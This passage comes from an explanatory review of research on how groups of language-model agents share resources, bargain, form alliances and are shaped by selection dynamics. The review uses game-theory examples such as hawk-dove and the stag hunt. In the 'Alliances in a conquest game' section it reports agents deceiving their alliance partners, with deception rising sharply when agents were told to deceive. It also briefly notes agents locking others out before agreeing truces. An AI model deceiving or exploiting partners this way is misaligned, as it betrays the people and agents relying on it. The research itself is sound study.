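In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) go further and argue that smarter agents can make the collective result worse. Their experiment used the El Farol bar problem, in which people enjoy going to a bar only if it isn't too crowded, and each must decide separately whether to go. In each round, three or four agents chose whether to request one unit of a shared resource. They could not communicate, but they knew the capacity and the total demand in recent rounds.

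When four agents shared a capacity of two, larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) requested too much in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for smaller models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku). If each agent decided by flipping a coin, three or four would make requests and overload the system in 31.25% of rounds on average.

The comparison between large and small models is weak, as Mori and Johnson partly acknowledge. They ran no significance tests on it, and the runs differed in several ways besides model size, including the personality that the prompt gave each agent. In groups of three with a capacity of one, cautious agents overloaded the system in 25% of rounds and optimistic ones in 89%, so a somewhat different mix of personalities could account for the whole 19-point gap.

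The coin-flipping comparison is also less damning than it looks, because the agents' goal was to maximize their own scores. An agent gained a point if it made a request and demand stayed within capacity, or if it held back and demand exceeded capacity. Otherwise it lost a point. Suppose that all four agents make requests with the same probability p. An agent does equally well either way when the chance that at most one other agent makes a request equals the chance that all three others do:

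(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³.

This gives p of about 0.65, and the system overloads in about 57% of rounds. The small models' overload rate of 53.8% is close to what self-interested agents would produce in this equilibrium. They may have been playing reasonably well in a game whose payoffs did not reward protecting the system.

The large models' 72.5% overload rate is harder to explain. Mori and Johnson suspect that similar reasoning leads the agents to make requests at the same time. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents that all received the same correct warning did make similar choices, and congestion persisted. But synchronized requests alone cannot explain the 72.5% rate. If the agents had requested two units per round on average, equal to the capacity, they could have overloaded the system in at most two-thirds of rounds,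 by making three requests in those rounds and none in the rest. To reach 72.5%, they must have requested more than the capacity on average.

Another result in the paper casts some doubt on the 72.5% figure. Mori and Johnson sorted the agents into types by behavior. Of the 20 large-model agents from groups of four, 19 were placed in a type that contributed to overloads in about 21% of rounds on average. But if those groups overloaded in 72.5% of rounds, and at least three of the four agents made a request each time, the average agent must have contributed to overloads in at least 54% of rounds. Both results can be right only if they come from different settings.

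*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) cites this experiment to support a broader claim. Johnson's own experiment used groups of seven very small, old language models. Groups were made more "sophisticated" by mixing different models, letting agents adapt over time and letting them form factions. More sophisticated groups overloaded the resource more often when it could serve fewer than about half of the agents, and less often when it could serve more. Because the more sophisticated groups did not use more capable models, the experiment does not test whether more intelligent agents do worse. It does suggest that any such effect could reverse when the resource is less scarce.

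### When strong and weak agents bargain

When agents differ in ability, they can cooperate and still divide the gains very unevenly. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured this with real belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and each received $100 to spend. Their agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals with no human involvement. In the market whose deals people carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

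The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent ran Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. People represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are roughly 12% to 13% of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

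The people with the weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, participants gave an average of 4.05 to deals by Opus and 4.06 to deals by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. That difference could easily be chance, but it would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 people had preferred Opus, so the test could have missed a moderate preference. People may also care more about getting a snowboard they like than about saving two dollars on it.

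Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices or the chance of a sale, so a user with a weaker model could not have counted on tougher instructions to make up for a worse deal.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had agents bargain over electronics, vehicles and real estate in a simulated market. It compared DeepSeek-R1, treated as the strong model, with GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models. Buyers with a weak agent paid 1% to 2% more than buyers with the strong one, and sellers with a weak agent received 7% to 14% less. These figures compare average dollar prices, so they mostly reflect the most expensive items, mainly real estate. The models are now old, and some of the weak ones had trouble following basic instructions. The smallest Qwen model exceeded its user's budget 12% of the time, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1.

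Such errors seem to become much rarer as models improve. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba to run 9,840 negotiations between a seller and a buyer who knew more about demand for the product. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. Mid-level models did so in 0.6%, and the most capable models never did. The most capable models also achieved 98.9% of the largest possible joint gain, compared with 91.0% for the weakest. However, they took longer to agree, which would offset some of the extra gain if delay were costly.

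Ability was a poorer predictor of who got the larger share. When GPT-5.2 was selling, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the gain and a buyer using the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. But when the top models from different companies negotiated with each other as sellers and buyers, Alibaba's Qwen kept only 27% of the gain as a seller, while Google's Gemini kept 48% in the same role. Qwen's low share seems to have come from its bargaining habits, not from a general lack of ability. The advantage Anthropic measured between two Claude models may therefore not hold for every pairing of a strong model with a weak one.

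*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes two proposed remedies for unequal bargaining: giving everyone a basic agent service, or using credentials to ensure that agents deal only with others of similar ability. The second would protect weaker agents from exploitation but also prevent trades between strong and weak agents that both users would want. The paper leaves open whether inequality between agents is worse than existing inequalities, and notes that agents could also help people deal with powerful online platforms.

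#### Alliances in a conquest game

Haggling over a price gives an agent few chances for betrayal. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces C2C, a board game in which alliances are useful but only one player can win. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each secretly aims to control two regions of the map. Players can see only the territories they hold or border. They can negotiate in private and reinforce each other's positions, but their agreements aren't binding.

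From the same 82 starting positions, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6% of games, while agents drawn at random from a pool of six stronger and weaker models won 22.0%. Gemini kept more of its agreements (77.7%, compared with 70.2% for the mixed pool), but it also deceived its partner in more negotiations (31.2%, compared with 20.2%). The deception figures are approximate because they come from a language model that read the agents' private reasoning.

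A player can be both reliable and deceptive if it keeps routine promises while hiding the plan behind them. For instance, it might honor a truce with a neighbor without mentioning that it needs the neighbor's territory to win. Keeping agreements also doesn't seem essential for winning. Human players kept only 65.4% of their agreements but won 41.5% of their games, about as often as Gemini.

The researchers also changed the agents' instructions. Agents that could not negotiate won 12.3% of games, compared with 22.2% for unmodified agents in a larger set of games, so alliances were valuable. Agents told to deceive when necessary won 32.7%. They deceived their partners in 83.0% of negotiations but still closed deals in 93.8% of them, almost exactly as often as without that instruction. Their opponents apparently either did not notice the deception or kept dealing with them anyway, and as long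 as that is true, deception will help agents win games like this one.

### Spotting lies and pooling facts

More capable models may be harder to deceive. Anthropic tested this by having an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based only on partly overlapping reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the agent that any of them might be unreliable. The agent could identify the liar only by noticing that one scout's reports contradicted those of the honest scouts.

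Newer Claude models did better at this. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%. But the liar followed a script and could not adapt. A capable agent trying to deceive Mythos 5 would probably mix in more truths and avoid claims that others could check.

Agents also need to recognize when a partner is right and everyone else is wrong. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favored the worse option, but each agent also had some facts the others lacked. To choose correctly, the agents had to mention their private facts and take each other's seriously. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of other Claude models did so only 17% to 36% of the time,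 which is worse than guessing. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups failed because they did not pool what they knew.

An agent could guard against liars by distrusting everyone, but it would then do badly on the other test, because it would ignore the one colleague with decisive evidence. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so it was not simply more suspicious or more trusting than the other models. This is good evidence that ability can improve an agent's judgment about whom to believe. The tests give little evidence about willingness to cooperate, because the agents had no reason to work against each other. In the backend experiment, where agents did have such a reason, some of Mythos 5's truces came only after one agent had locked the others out. Anthropic concludes that an agent's ability to carry out tasks and its tendency to act well toward others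 can vary independently.

Even skill at working together does not always improve with other abilities. In Anthropic's fantasy-game experiment, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided the conflicting changes that older models made, but mainly by working on separate files. Of the five models tested, only Sonnet 5 edited the same files as its teammates and still got most of its changes accepted. Groups of 45 agents found 266 security flaws with Mythos Preview and 41 with Opus 4.8, but most of that work did not require one agent to build on another's.

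## Why selection need not leave one type of agent

The mix of agents in a market or codebase changes over time because users keep and copy the agents that earn more. Someone whose colleague's agent gets better prices may switch to the same model or copy its instructions, and a company will run more copies of an agent that brings in money. Selection is any process like this, in which types of agent that do better become more common. A type can be a model, a set of instructions or both.

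Selection need not leave only one type of agent, because how well an agent does often depends on which other agents it meets. The type that does best can therefore change as the population changes.

### The replicator equation

The usual mathematical description of selection is the replicator equation:

dx/dt = x × (f − F)

Here x is the share of the population that belongs to a given type, f is that type's average payoff, and F is the average payoff of the whole population. The left side is the rate at which the share changes. A type spreads if its average payoff is above the population's and shrinks if it is below, and it changes faster when the gap is larger. A common type gains more in absolute terms than a rare one with the same advantage, because there are more users to copy. A type with no users stays at zero, so the equation cannot introduce new types.

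Selection doesn't require agents to want to spread, or users to understand why one agent does better than another. The population stops changing when all the remaining types earn the same. That happens if only one type is left, but it can also happen with several.

### Hawks and doves

The standard example of a lasting mixture is the hawk-dove game, which grew out of a 1973 paper on animal fights by the biologist John Maynard Smith and George Price. *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* (Grodwohl and Parker, 2023) traces how the game spread to other fields.

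Suppose two agents both want a prize worth 4, such as time on a graphics processor. A hawk tries to take all of it and fights if the other agent resists. A dove will share the prize equally but gives it up rather than fight. When two hawks fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by 10, perhaps because it loses a day's work. Each hawk's expected payoff is therefore 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −3. The table gives the payoff to the agent in each row.

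| | Meets a hawk | Meets a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −3 | 4 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 2 |

If a share h of the population are hawks, a hawk earns 4 − 7h on average and a dove earns 2 − 2h. When 20% are hawks, hawks earn 2.6 and doves 1.6, so hawks spread. When 60% are hawks, hawks earn −0.2 and doves 0.8, so doves spread. The population settles at h = 0.4, where both types earn 1.2, and it returns there after any small disturbance. Neither type can take over because each earns more than the other when it is rare.

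This outcome is stable but not especially good. In a population of doves, each agent would earn 2 per meeting, so selection has lowered every agent's payoff by 0.8. Making fights more dangerous would raise payoffs. If an injury lowered an agent's payoff by 20, only 20% of the population would be hawks and everyone would earn 1.6.

A 40% share of hawks can mean that four agents in ten always fight, or that every agent fights four times in ten. Grodwohl and Parker recall that the early theorists were unsure which the mathematics described. The difference matters to anyone testing AI agents, because a single model that everybody uses could produce the second kind of mixture.

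The result also depends on how users decide what to copy. The replicator equation assumes that types spread according to their average earnings. *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics* instead analyzes a process in which agents imitate the partners they interact with. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk earns 4 and the dove earns 0, so doves turn into hawks and never the reverse. The only stable population is then all hawks, earning −3 each. Users who adopt whichever agent has just beaten theirs could end up much worse off than users who compare long-run results.

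### When one agent is stronger

The first hawk-dove models assumed that both sides were equally strong. Geoff Parker, who had watched male dung flies fight over females, thought this was a mistake, because one male was usually larger or already held the female. He proposed that animals settle most contests by assessing which of them is stronger and how much each has to gain.

Suppose the stronger of two agents wins 90% of fights, with the same prize of 4 and the same loss of 10 from injury. It expects 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6 from a fight, which is better than the 0 it gets by yielding. If the other agent is willing to share, claiming everything brings 4 instead of 2. The stronger agent therefore does best by claiming the whole prize whatever the other does. The weaker agent expects 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 10 = −8.6 from a fight, so it yields, and the stronger agent takes the whole prize without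 a fight.

This order disappears if injuries are mild enough, even when the gap in ability stays the same. The weaker agent gains from fighting if 0.1 × 4 is more than 0.9 times the loss from an injury, so the loss must be below about 0.44. If it is 0.3, the weaker agent expects 0.13 from a fight and the stronger one 3.57, so both fight every time.

| Stronger agent's chance of winning | Cost of losing a fight | Expected from a fight (stronger, weaker) | What happens |
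|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 2.6, −8.6 | The stronger claims and the weaker yields |
| 90% | 0.3 | 3.57, 0.13 | Both fight |
| 60% | 10 | −1.6, −4.4 | Either may yield |

In the last case, both agents do worse by fighting than by yielding, so each wants to yield if it expects the other to claim. The weaker agent could end up with the prize if both expect it to. With an injury cost of 10, strength alone determines who gets the prize only if the stronger agent would win more than about 71% of fights.

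Agents that could bargain would avoid the fights in the second row. Any deal that gave the weaker agent between 0.13 and 0.43 would be better for both than fighting, but the hawk-dove game allows only an equal split or no split.

*Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game* (Hall, Porter and Dawkins, 2019) simulated repeated contests between the same two animals. It compared 16 strategies, some of which took relative strength into account. Lasting dominance, where one animal always claims the resource and the other always yields, was stable in most situations. Sharing was stable only when fights did little harm and the animals were about equally strong.

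Agents share only when each can believably threaten to fight if the other grabs. If the penalty for losing a fight is 1, two evenly matched agents each expect 1.5 from fighting. That is better than yielding but worse than the 2 they get by sharing, so each can punish a grab by fighting, and the game becomes a repeated prisoner's dilemma. But if the stronger agent wins more than 60% of the time, it expects more than 2 from fighting and has no reason to share. If the penalty is 10, neither agent wants to carry out the threat.

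When the animals did not know who was stronger, those with the most successful strategies fought for a limited time to find out and then settled into a stable relationship without fights. AI agents that meet as strangers might do the same, though even a short period of fighting could use up a lot of resources on a shared server.

Dominance may also be less durable among AI agents than among animals, because a user can replace a weak agent with a strong one. Suppose agents of a stronger model always take the prize from agents of a weaker one, while agents of the same model are evenly matched and earn 1.2. Agents of the stronger model earn more whatever the mix of the two models, so users who are free to switch will all choose the stronger one. The agents will then be equally strong and will return to the original game, with 40% hawks. Dominance based on strength lasts only if something, such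 as a lower price, keeps some users on the weaker model.

### The stag hunt

In other games, such as the stag hunt, a type does better as it becomes more common. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. For coding agents, the stag might be a shared set of tests that is useful only if both agents maintain it. Suppose each agent gets 4 if both maintain the tests, an agent that maintains them alone gets 0, and an agent that plays safe gets 3 whatever the other does.

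If a share s of the population makes the effort, an agent that does so earns 4s on average. This is more than the 3 it would earn without the effort only if s is above 75%. In a population that starts at 70%, effort earns 2.8 and dies out, so every agent ends up earning 3. In one that starts at 80%, effort earns 3.2 and spreads until every agent earns 4. The two populations have the same types of agent and the same rules, and differ only in their starting shares.

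A small change at the right time can therefore have a permanent effect. A company that ran a tenth of the agents could move the first population from 70% to 80% by changing its agents' instructions. Lowering the payoff of playing safe from 3 to 2 would also work, because the threshold would fall to 50%. Matching similar agents with each other would work too. If a quarter of all meetings were between agents of the same type and the rest were random, effort would spread from any share above two-thirds.

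Reciprocity in the repeated prisoner's dilemma also spreads only when enough agents practise it. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier and a 90% chance of another round, an agent playing the grim strategy earns 16 more than a defector would against another grim player, and 1 less against a defector. If all the other agents always defect, the grim strategy therefore spreads when more than 1 in 17 agents play it.

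| Chance of another round | Share of grim players needed before they spread |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6% |
| 75% | 20% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 50% or less | They cannot spread |

Selection can thus leave a population permanently mixed, as in hawk-dove, or make it all one type, as in the stag hunt, where the starting mix determines which type prevails. Whether selection favors selfish AI depends on the payoffs, on who meets whom, and sometimes on history, not just on whether agents compete.

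### Selection among strategies that models wrote

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, studied how selection might act on language-model agents. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and ChatGPT-4o then turned each strategy into a short program. They used three styles of prompt: a plain request, a request followed by a round of self-criticism and rewriting, and a story about a situation such as a trade negotiation. For each model and prompt style, they collected 25 strategies of each kind.

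Twelve agents then played one another in matches of 1,000 rounds. Each agent had a fixed attitude and picked a strategy of that kind at random for every match. After all the matches, the simulation copied one agent, chosen with probability proportional to its total payoff, and the copy replaced an agent chosen at random. This cycle, called a Moran process, repeated until all twelve agents had the same attitude. The researchers ran the process 100 times for each condition. Populations started with either four or eight aggressive agents, and the rest were split evenly between cooperative and neutral. In some conditions, noise gave each move a 10% chance of turning into its opposite.

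Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, running each condition 500 times. In this version, each model also coded its own strategies, so differences between models could partly reflect how well they code.

If attitude made no difference to payoffs, aggressive agents would take over in one-third of the populations that started with four of them and two-thirds of those that started with eight. The table compares these rates with how often aggressive agents actually took over, averaged over all models and prompt styles, with the lowest and highest results in parentheses.

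| Aggressive agents at the start | Noise | Benchmark | 2025 experiment | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | None | 33% | 13% (4–19%) | 13% (2–27%) |
| 4 of 12 | 10% | 33% | 23% (15–37%) | 29% (14–40%) |
| 8 of 12 | None | 67% | 46% (35–66%) | 42% (12–65%) |
| 8 of 12 | 10% | 67% | 57% (41–63%) | 65% (52–77%) |

Without noise, aggression did worse than the benchmark for every model and prompt style, from both starting points. The theory predicts this for such long matches, since two reciprocators can earn 3 per round for nearly a thousand rounds. Cooperative and neutral strategies both worked roughly like tit-for-tat and almost always cooperated with each other, so it matters little which of the two took over.

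#### What the starting mix changed

Aggression took over much more often when it started with eight agents, but some of that increase would occur even if all the agents were identical. Finding a real tipping point like the one in the stag hunt requires looking at the payoffs.

ChatGPT-4o's strategies from the plain prompt had a tipping point. Against an aggressive strategy, another aggressive strategy earned 1.81 per round and a cooperative one earned 1.55. Against a cooperative strategy, another cooperative strategy earned 3.00 and an aggressive one earned 2.09. Against either type, then, a strategy of the same type earned more. In a population with eight aggressive agents, two cooperative and two neutral, all three attitudes earned about 1.94 per round, so the population started almost exactly at the tipping point. Aggression took over in 66% of runs, as the benchmark would suggest. When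 the population started with four aggressive agents, aggression took over in only 14%.

After self-criticism, the tipping point disappeared. ChatGPT-4o's cooperative strategies earned more than its aggressive ones against every kind of opponent, so selection always favored cooperation. Aggression still took over in 49% of runs that started with eight aggressive agents, because chance has a large effect in a population of twelve.

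These aggressive strategies earned less overall than the cooperative ones, but still slightly outscored them when the two played each other, by 2.57 to 2.53. If users copied whichever agent had beaten theirs, they would spread the strategy that earned less, as in the all-hawk population.

#### What noise changed

Noise made aggression more successful on average. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise can hide aggression, since a player cannot tell a deliberate defection from an accidental one. Noise also damages reciprocity directly, because two players that strictly copy each other's last move will answer an accidental defection with another. In a long noisy match, they average 2.25 points per round instead of the 3 they would get without noise.

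But in most cases noise seems to have weakened selection rather than made it favor aggression. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet's self-criticized strategies, for example, noise reduced the difference between aggressive and cooperative payoffs to about 0.03 per round. Aggression took over in 37% of runs from four agents and 60% from eight, both close to the benchmark. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly exceeded the benchmark, with aggression taking over in 73% and 77% of runs from eight agents under two of the three prompt styles. For that model, noise and a bad start together probably gave aggression an advantage.

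#### Which model or which prompt

The style of prompt affected the outcome at least as much as the company behind the model did, so the results do not clearly support Zúñiga Bolívar's conclusion that the company is the best predictor. In runs without noise that started with eight aggressive agents, aggression took over between 32% and 53% of the time depending on the model, averaged over prompt styles. Averaged over models, it took over 24% of the time with the plain prompt and 51% with each of the other two. Google's two models also differed from each other.

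With Claude Sonnet 4.6, aggressive agents took over in 12% of runs with the plain prompt and in 59% after self-criticism, from the same starting point. However, the revised strategies were aggressive mainly in name. They earned 2.43 per round against each other, compared with 1.00 for the original ones, which defected against each other every time. If neutral populations earn about as much as cooperative ones, the average payoff at the end of a run would be about 2.7 with either prompt. The effect of an "aggressive" takeover on welfare therefore depends on how the agents actually play.

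Neither experiment could have found a lasting mixture, because a Moran process with no new arrivals always ends with one type if it runs long enough, even in the hawk-dove game. The experiments are therefore evidence about which type is likely to take over, but not about whether one has to. Running the process more often also cannot correct for an unusual set of strategies, since all the runs for a given model and prompt drew on the same 75 strategies.

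### Selection with models choosing every move

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros ended the selection process while more than one type remained. Their language models also chose each move during play instead of writing a strategy in advance. Most of their seven tournaments began with 24 agents: two copies each of a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten traditional strategies, including tit-for-tat and one that played at random. After each of the first four of five phases, the researchers multiplied the number of copies of each type by the square of its score relative to the average, then rounded to whole agents.

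The table shows how the final populations depended on the chance that a match would end after each round, for the more advanced pair of models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini.

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Types left | Largest groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 of 12 | A strategy that infers what its opponent is playing (7 agents), GPT-4o-mini (3) |
| 25% | 12 of 12 | None: every type still had 2 agents |
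| 75% | 2 of 12 | Gemini (16), suspicious tit-for-tat (8) |

These results fit the thresholds for reciprocity fairly well. A population that began with many reciprocators was well above the 6% or 20% needed in the first two conditions, and in the third the chance of another round was too low for reciprocity to spread. GPT-4o-mini still cooperated in 96% of its moves there and disappeared by the third phase. The two types left in that condition behaved alike, because suspicious tit-for-tat opens by defecting and then copies its opponent, so it always defects against a defector.

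Payne and Alloui-Cros describe the 25% condition as a stable equilibrium, but rounding may explain much of the stability. A type with two agents could gain a third only if it scored about 12% above the average, so smaller advantages had no effect. Under the replicator equation, a small advantage would add up over time. In a longer tournament with thousands of agents, some types might have slowly disappeared.

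The effect of the starting mix is less certain, because the researchers ran each condition only once. With an older pair of models and a 10% chance of ending, the largest groups were two traditional strategies, win-stay lose-shift (6 agents) and grim (5). With the newer pair, each stayed at 2 agents. Replacing only four of the 24 agents may have changed which of the others did best, but the difference could also be due to luck.

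In one tournament, the researchers added noise by putting a random player back into the population in every phase. This did not make the population more aggressive. Nine types were left at the end, and a version of tit-for-tat that sometimes forgives a defection doubled from two agents to four. This noise differs somewhat from that in the Moran experiments, where every agent made mistakes.

The last tournament began with four copies each of Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini, GPT-4o-mini, the inferring strategy and the random player. It ended with five copies of Claude 3 Haiku, six of Gemini, three of GPT-4o-mini, six of the inferring strategy and none of the random player. All three language models cooperated in more than 92% of their moves, so selection had few differences to act on. A mixture can last for some time simply because its members treat each other well and so earn similar amounts.

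### From tournaments to deployed agents

In all these experiments, an agent's score in a game was the only thing that helped it spread. People choose real agents for many other reasons. If one model writes much better code than another, users will adopt it even if it handles conflicts badly, and its way of handling conflicts will spread too. An aggressive or cooperative type could therefore become common without gaining anything from its aggression or cooperation.

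Users may also not know how much their agents earn from dealing with others. In Anthropic's market experiment, for example, people with weaker agents did not seem to notice that they got worse deals. Prices, habit and the trouble of switching further slow copying. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that their larger simulation leaves out brand loyalty and switching costs, although it lets users with different models play in the same group.

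Developers can also change the types themselves. A Moran process can only copy existing agents, but a developer can retrain a model overnight and change the behavior of every agent that uses it. A developer whose model ran all the agents in the hawk-dove game would have good reason to make them all doves, since each would then earn 2 instead of 1.2. But if another company could add its own agents, a single hawk among those doves would earn 4.

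## What happens when different models share a group

In many experiments, every agent in a group runs the same model, which researchers call self-play. Self-play takes few resources, and its results are easy to interpret. But agents in real use will often meet agents built on other models, and results from groups of copies may not carry over to these mixed groups.

One reason is that very different strategies can look identical among copies. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that always cooperates earns 30 over ten rounds with a copy of itself, and so does an agent that plays tit-for-tat, because neither pair ever defects. Against an agent that always defects, the unconditional cooperator earns nothing and its partner earns 50, while tit-for-tat earns 9 and its partner earns 14.

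*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) paired four models, three large and one much smaller, in every combination. In the prisoner's dilemma, the large models always cooperated with copies of themselves and with each other. Every pair that included the small model ended in mutual defection, because the small model defected and its partner responded in kind. Testing the large models only in self-play would not have revealed any of this defection. This is a more extreme case of the overestimate in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*.

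Copies of a model also tend to make the same choice. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that this helps in coordination games and stag hunts, where agents gain by matching, and hurts when they need to take different roles. Self-play can therefore overstate how well a model matches its partners' choices and understate how well it divides up work with them.

Different models can sometimes share a group without trouble. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) added one Grok 3 Mini agent to teams of o4-mini agents. Teams made up only of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, teams made up only of o4-mini averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. Older agents trained by trial and error had done much worse with unfamiliar partners than with copies of themselves. But all Hanabi players share one goal, so nobody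 can gain by exploiting a partner.

A mixed group can do worse than its members did in self-play because they act differently around unfamiliar partners. It can also do worse when every agent acts as usual, if their usual actions combine badly. Anyone trying to fix the group needs to know which has happened, because replacing one agent may change how all the others behave if they respond to their partners, but otherwise changes only that agent's actions.

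### A target that six players must reach together

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, ran 3,950 games about avoiding a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool and then sees what the others put in. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep what they have left. If it falls short, the disaster happens with probability p and they lose everything.

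A fair share of the target is 120 ÷ 6 = 20 units per player, or 2 per round. If everyone pays a fair share, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each player expects 40(1 − p). Paying is better when

20 > 40(1 − p),

so the risk must be above one-half. At a risk of 10%, a group that ignores the target expects 36 units per player. At 90%, it expects only 4.

Even when the risk of catastrophe is high, contributing makes sense only if others contribute too, because no player can meet the 120-unit target alone. The game then resembles the stag hunt, with one equilibrium in which nobody contributes and others in which the group exactly meets the target. Within any one game, however, whoever contributes least does best on average, because all six players share the same pool and face the same risk.

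The researchers tested one model from each of five developers. In self-play, they used eleven levels of risk, from zero to certainty. A group that always made the best choice for its level of risk would average 25.5 units per player.

| Model | Units paid per player at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Average payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
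| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

All the models except Grok paid roughly a fair share at every risk above zero. Grok paid far more than the target required, so its groups always succeeded and its players had little left. People respond to risk much more strongly. In the original version of the experiment, human groups reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

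#### Why the models paid at low risk

Four of the five models paid units even when there was no risk, which helped nobody. A strong dislike of risk might make it reasonable to pay to avoid a 10% chance of losing everything, but it cannot explain these payments.

The prompt partly explains this. It described the pool as a "climate account" and didn't specify a goal for the players. Neutral wording changed little, but adding that only the player's own final payoff mattered reduced payments at zero risk to 0.3 units for Haiku, 1.4 for Gemini and 4.8 for Qwen. Grok still paid 36.7. Even with this instruction, Haiku and Gemini paid about 20 units at a risk of 10%. Only Luna paid little at low risk (7.7 units) and a full share at high risk (20.1).

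Ignorance of the odds does not seem to be the main problem for Haiku, Gemini and Luna. When the researchers asked them in separate calls whether paying or keeping gave the higher average payoff, the models mostly answered correctly. Their answers changed with the risk, but their play hardly changed. An equal split may simply be the obvious choice, since collecting 120 units from six players over ten rounds takes 2 units per player per round, and 2 is one of the options.

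The models responded to their partners. With five scripted players who always paid 4, Luna paid only 4.5 units in total, while with five who always paid 2, it paid 20. For every model except Grok, the type of scripted partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in payments, and the risk explained almost none. But the responses were often poor. When the scripted partners never paid, the group could not reach the target, yet Qwen paid 29.9 units, about 12 of them after it was certain that the group would fail.

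### How one missed payment sank a group

Qwen's groups nearly always failed in self-play because its agents typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, which left the pool at 108. All of those groups would have succeeded if each agent had repeated its ninth-round move in the last round.

Huynh and colleagues then tested groups that mixed two models in every combination, at risks of 10%, 50% and 90%. The table shows how often groups with some Qwen agents reached the target.

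| Other model | Six agents of that model | Five of that model, one Qwen | One of that model, five Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 37% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 30% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 100% | 83% |

Adding up what each model usually pays explains most of this. Five Gemini agents pay 100 units in total and a Qwen agent that skips the last round pays 18, so the group ends at 118 and fails by a single payment. Haiku agents pay about 21 units each, so five of them and one Qwen agent reach about 123. Haiku's slight overpayment, which looks like a small inefficiency in self-play, covers a missed payment in a mixed group.

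Mixing models therefore changed the result for Gemini's groups without changing any agent's behavior much. Gemini could hardly have adapted, because a Qwen agent looks just like a fair-share player until the final round, when it is too late to respond.

Qwen does not seem to have been exploiting its partners. A clever free-rider would skip the last payment only when the group could succeed without it, but Qwen skipped it 93% of the time whether or not it was needed. At 90% risk, this greatly reduced Qwen's own earnings. In a group with five Gemini agents, it earned about 9.5 units, when one more payment of 2 would have secured it about 20.

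Luna was more selective, skipping the last payment only 2% of the time when the group needed it and 53% of the time when the other five could reach the target by paying 2 each. Skipping in the second case is sensible for one agent but risky when all six are copies of Luna. If the pool stands at 110 and each agent has an even chance of skipping, the group reaches 120 only 11% of the time, because it falls short if more than one agent skips. From 112, it succeeds 34% of the time. Luna's own groups reached the target in 92% of games when they were exactly on schedule before the last round, but in only 27% when they were ahead. The mechanism is clear enough, although the second figure comes from just 26 games.

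The failures depend on the prompt's wording. When the researchers removed two phrases that hinted at an equal split, Qwen's average payment at 10% and 90% risk rose from 18.4 units to 34.7, and its groups began to reach the target. Qwen's effect on other models may therefore be quite different under another prompt, but the researchers did not repeat the mixed games with the new wording.

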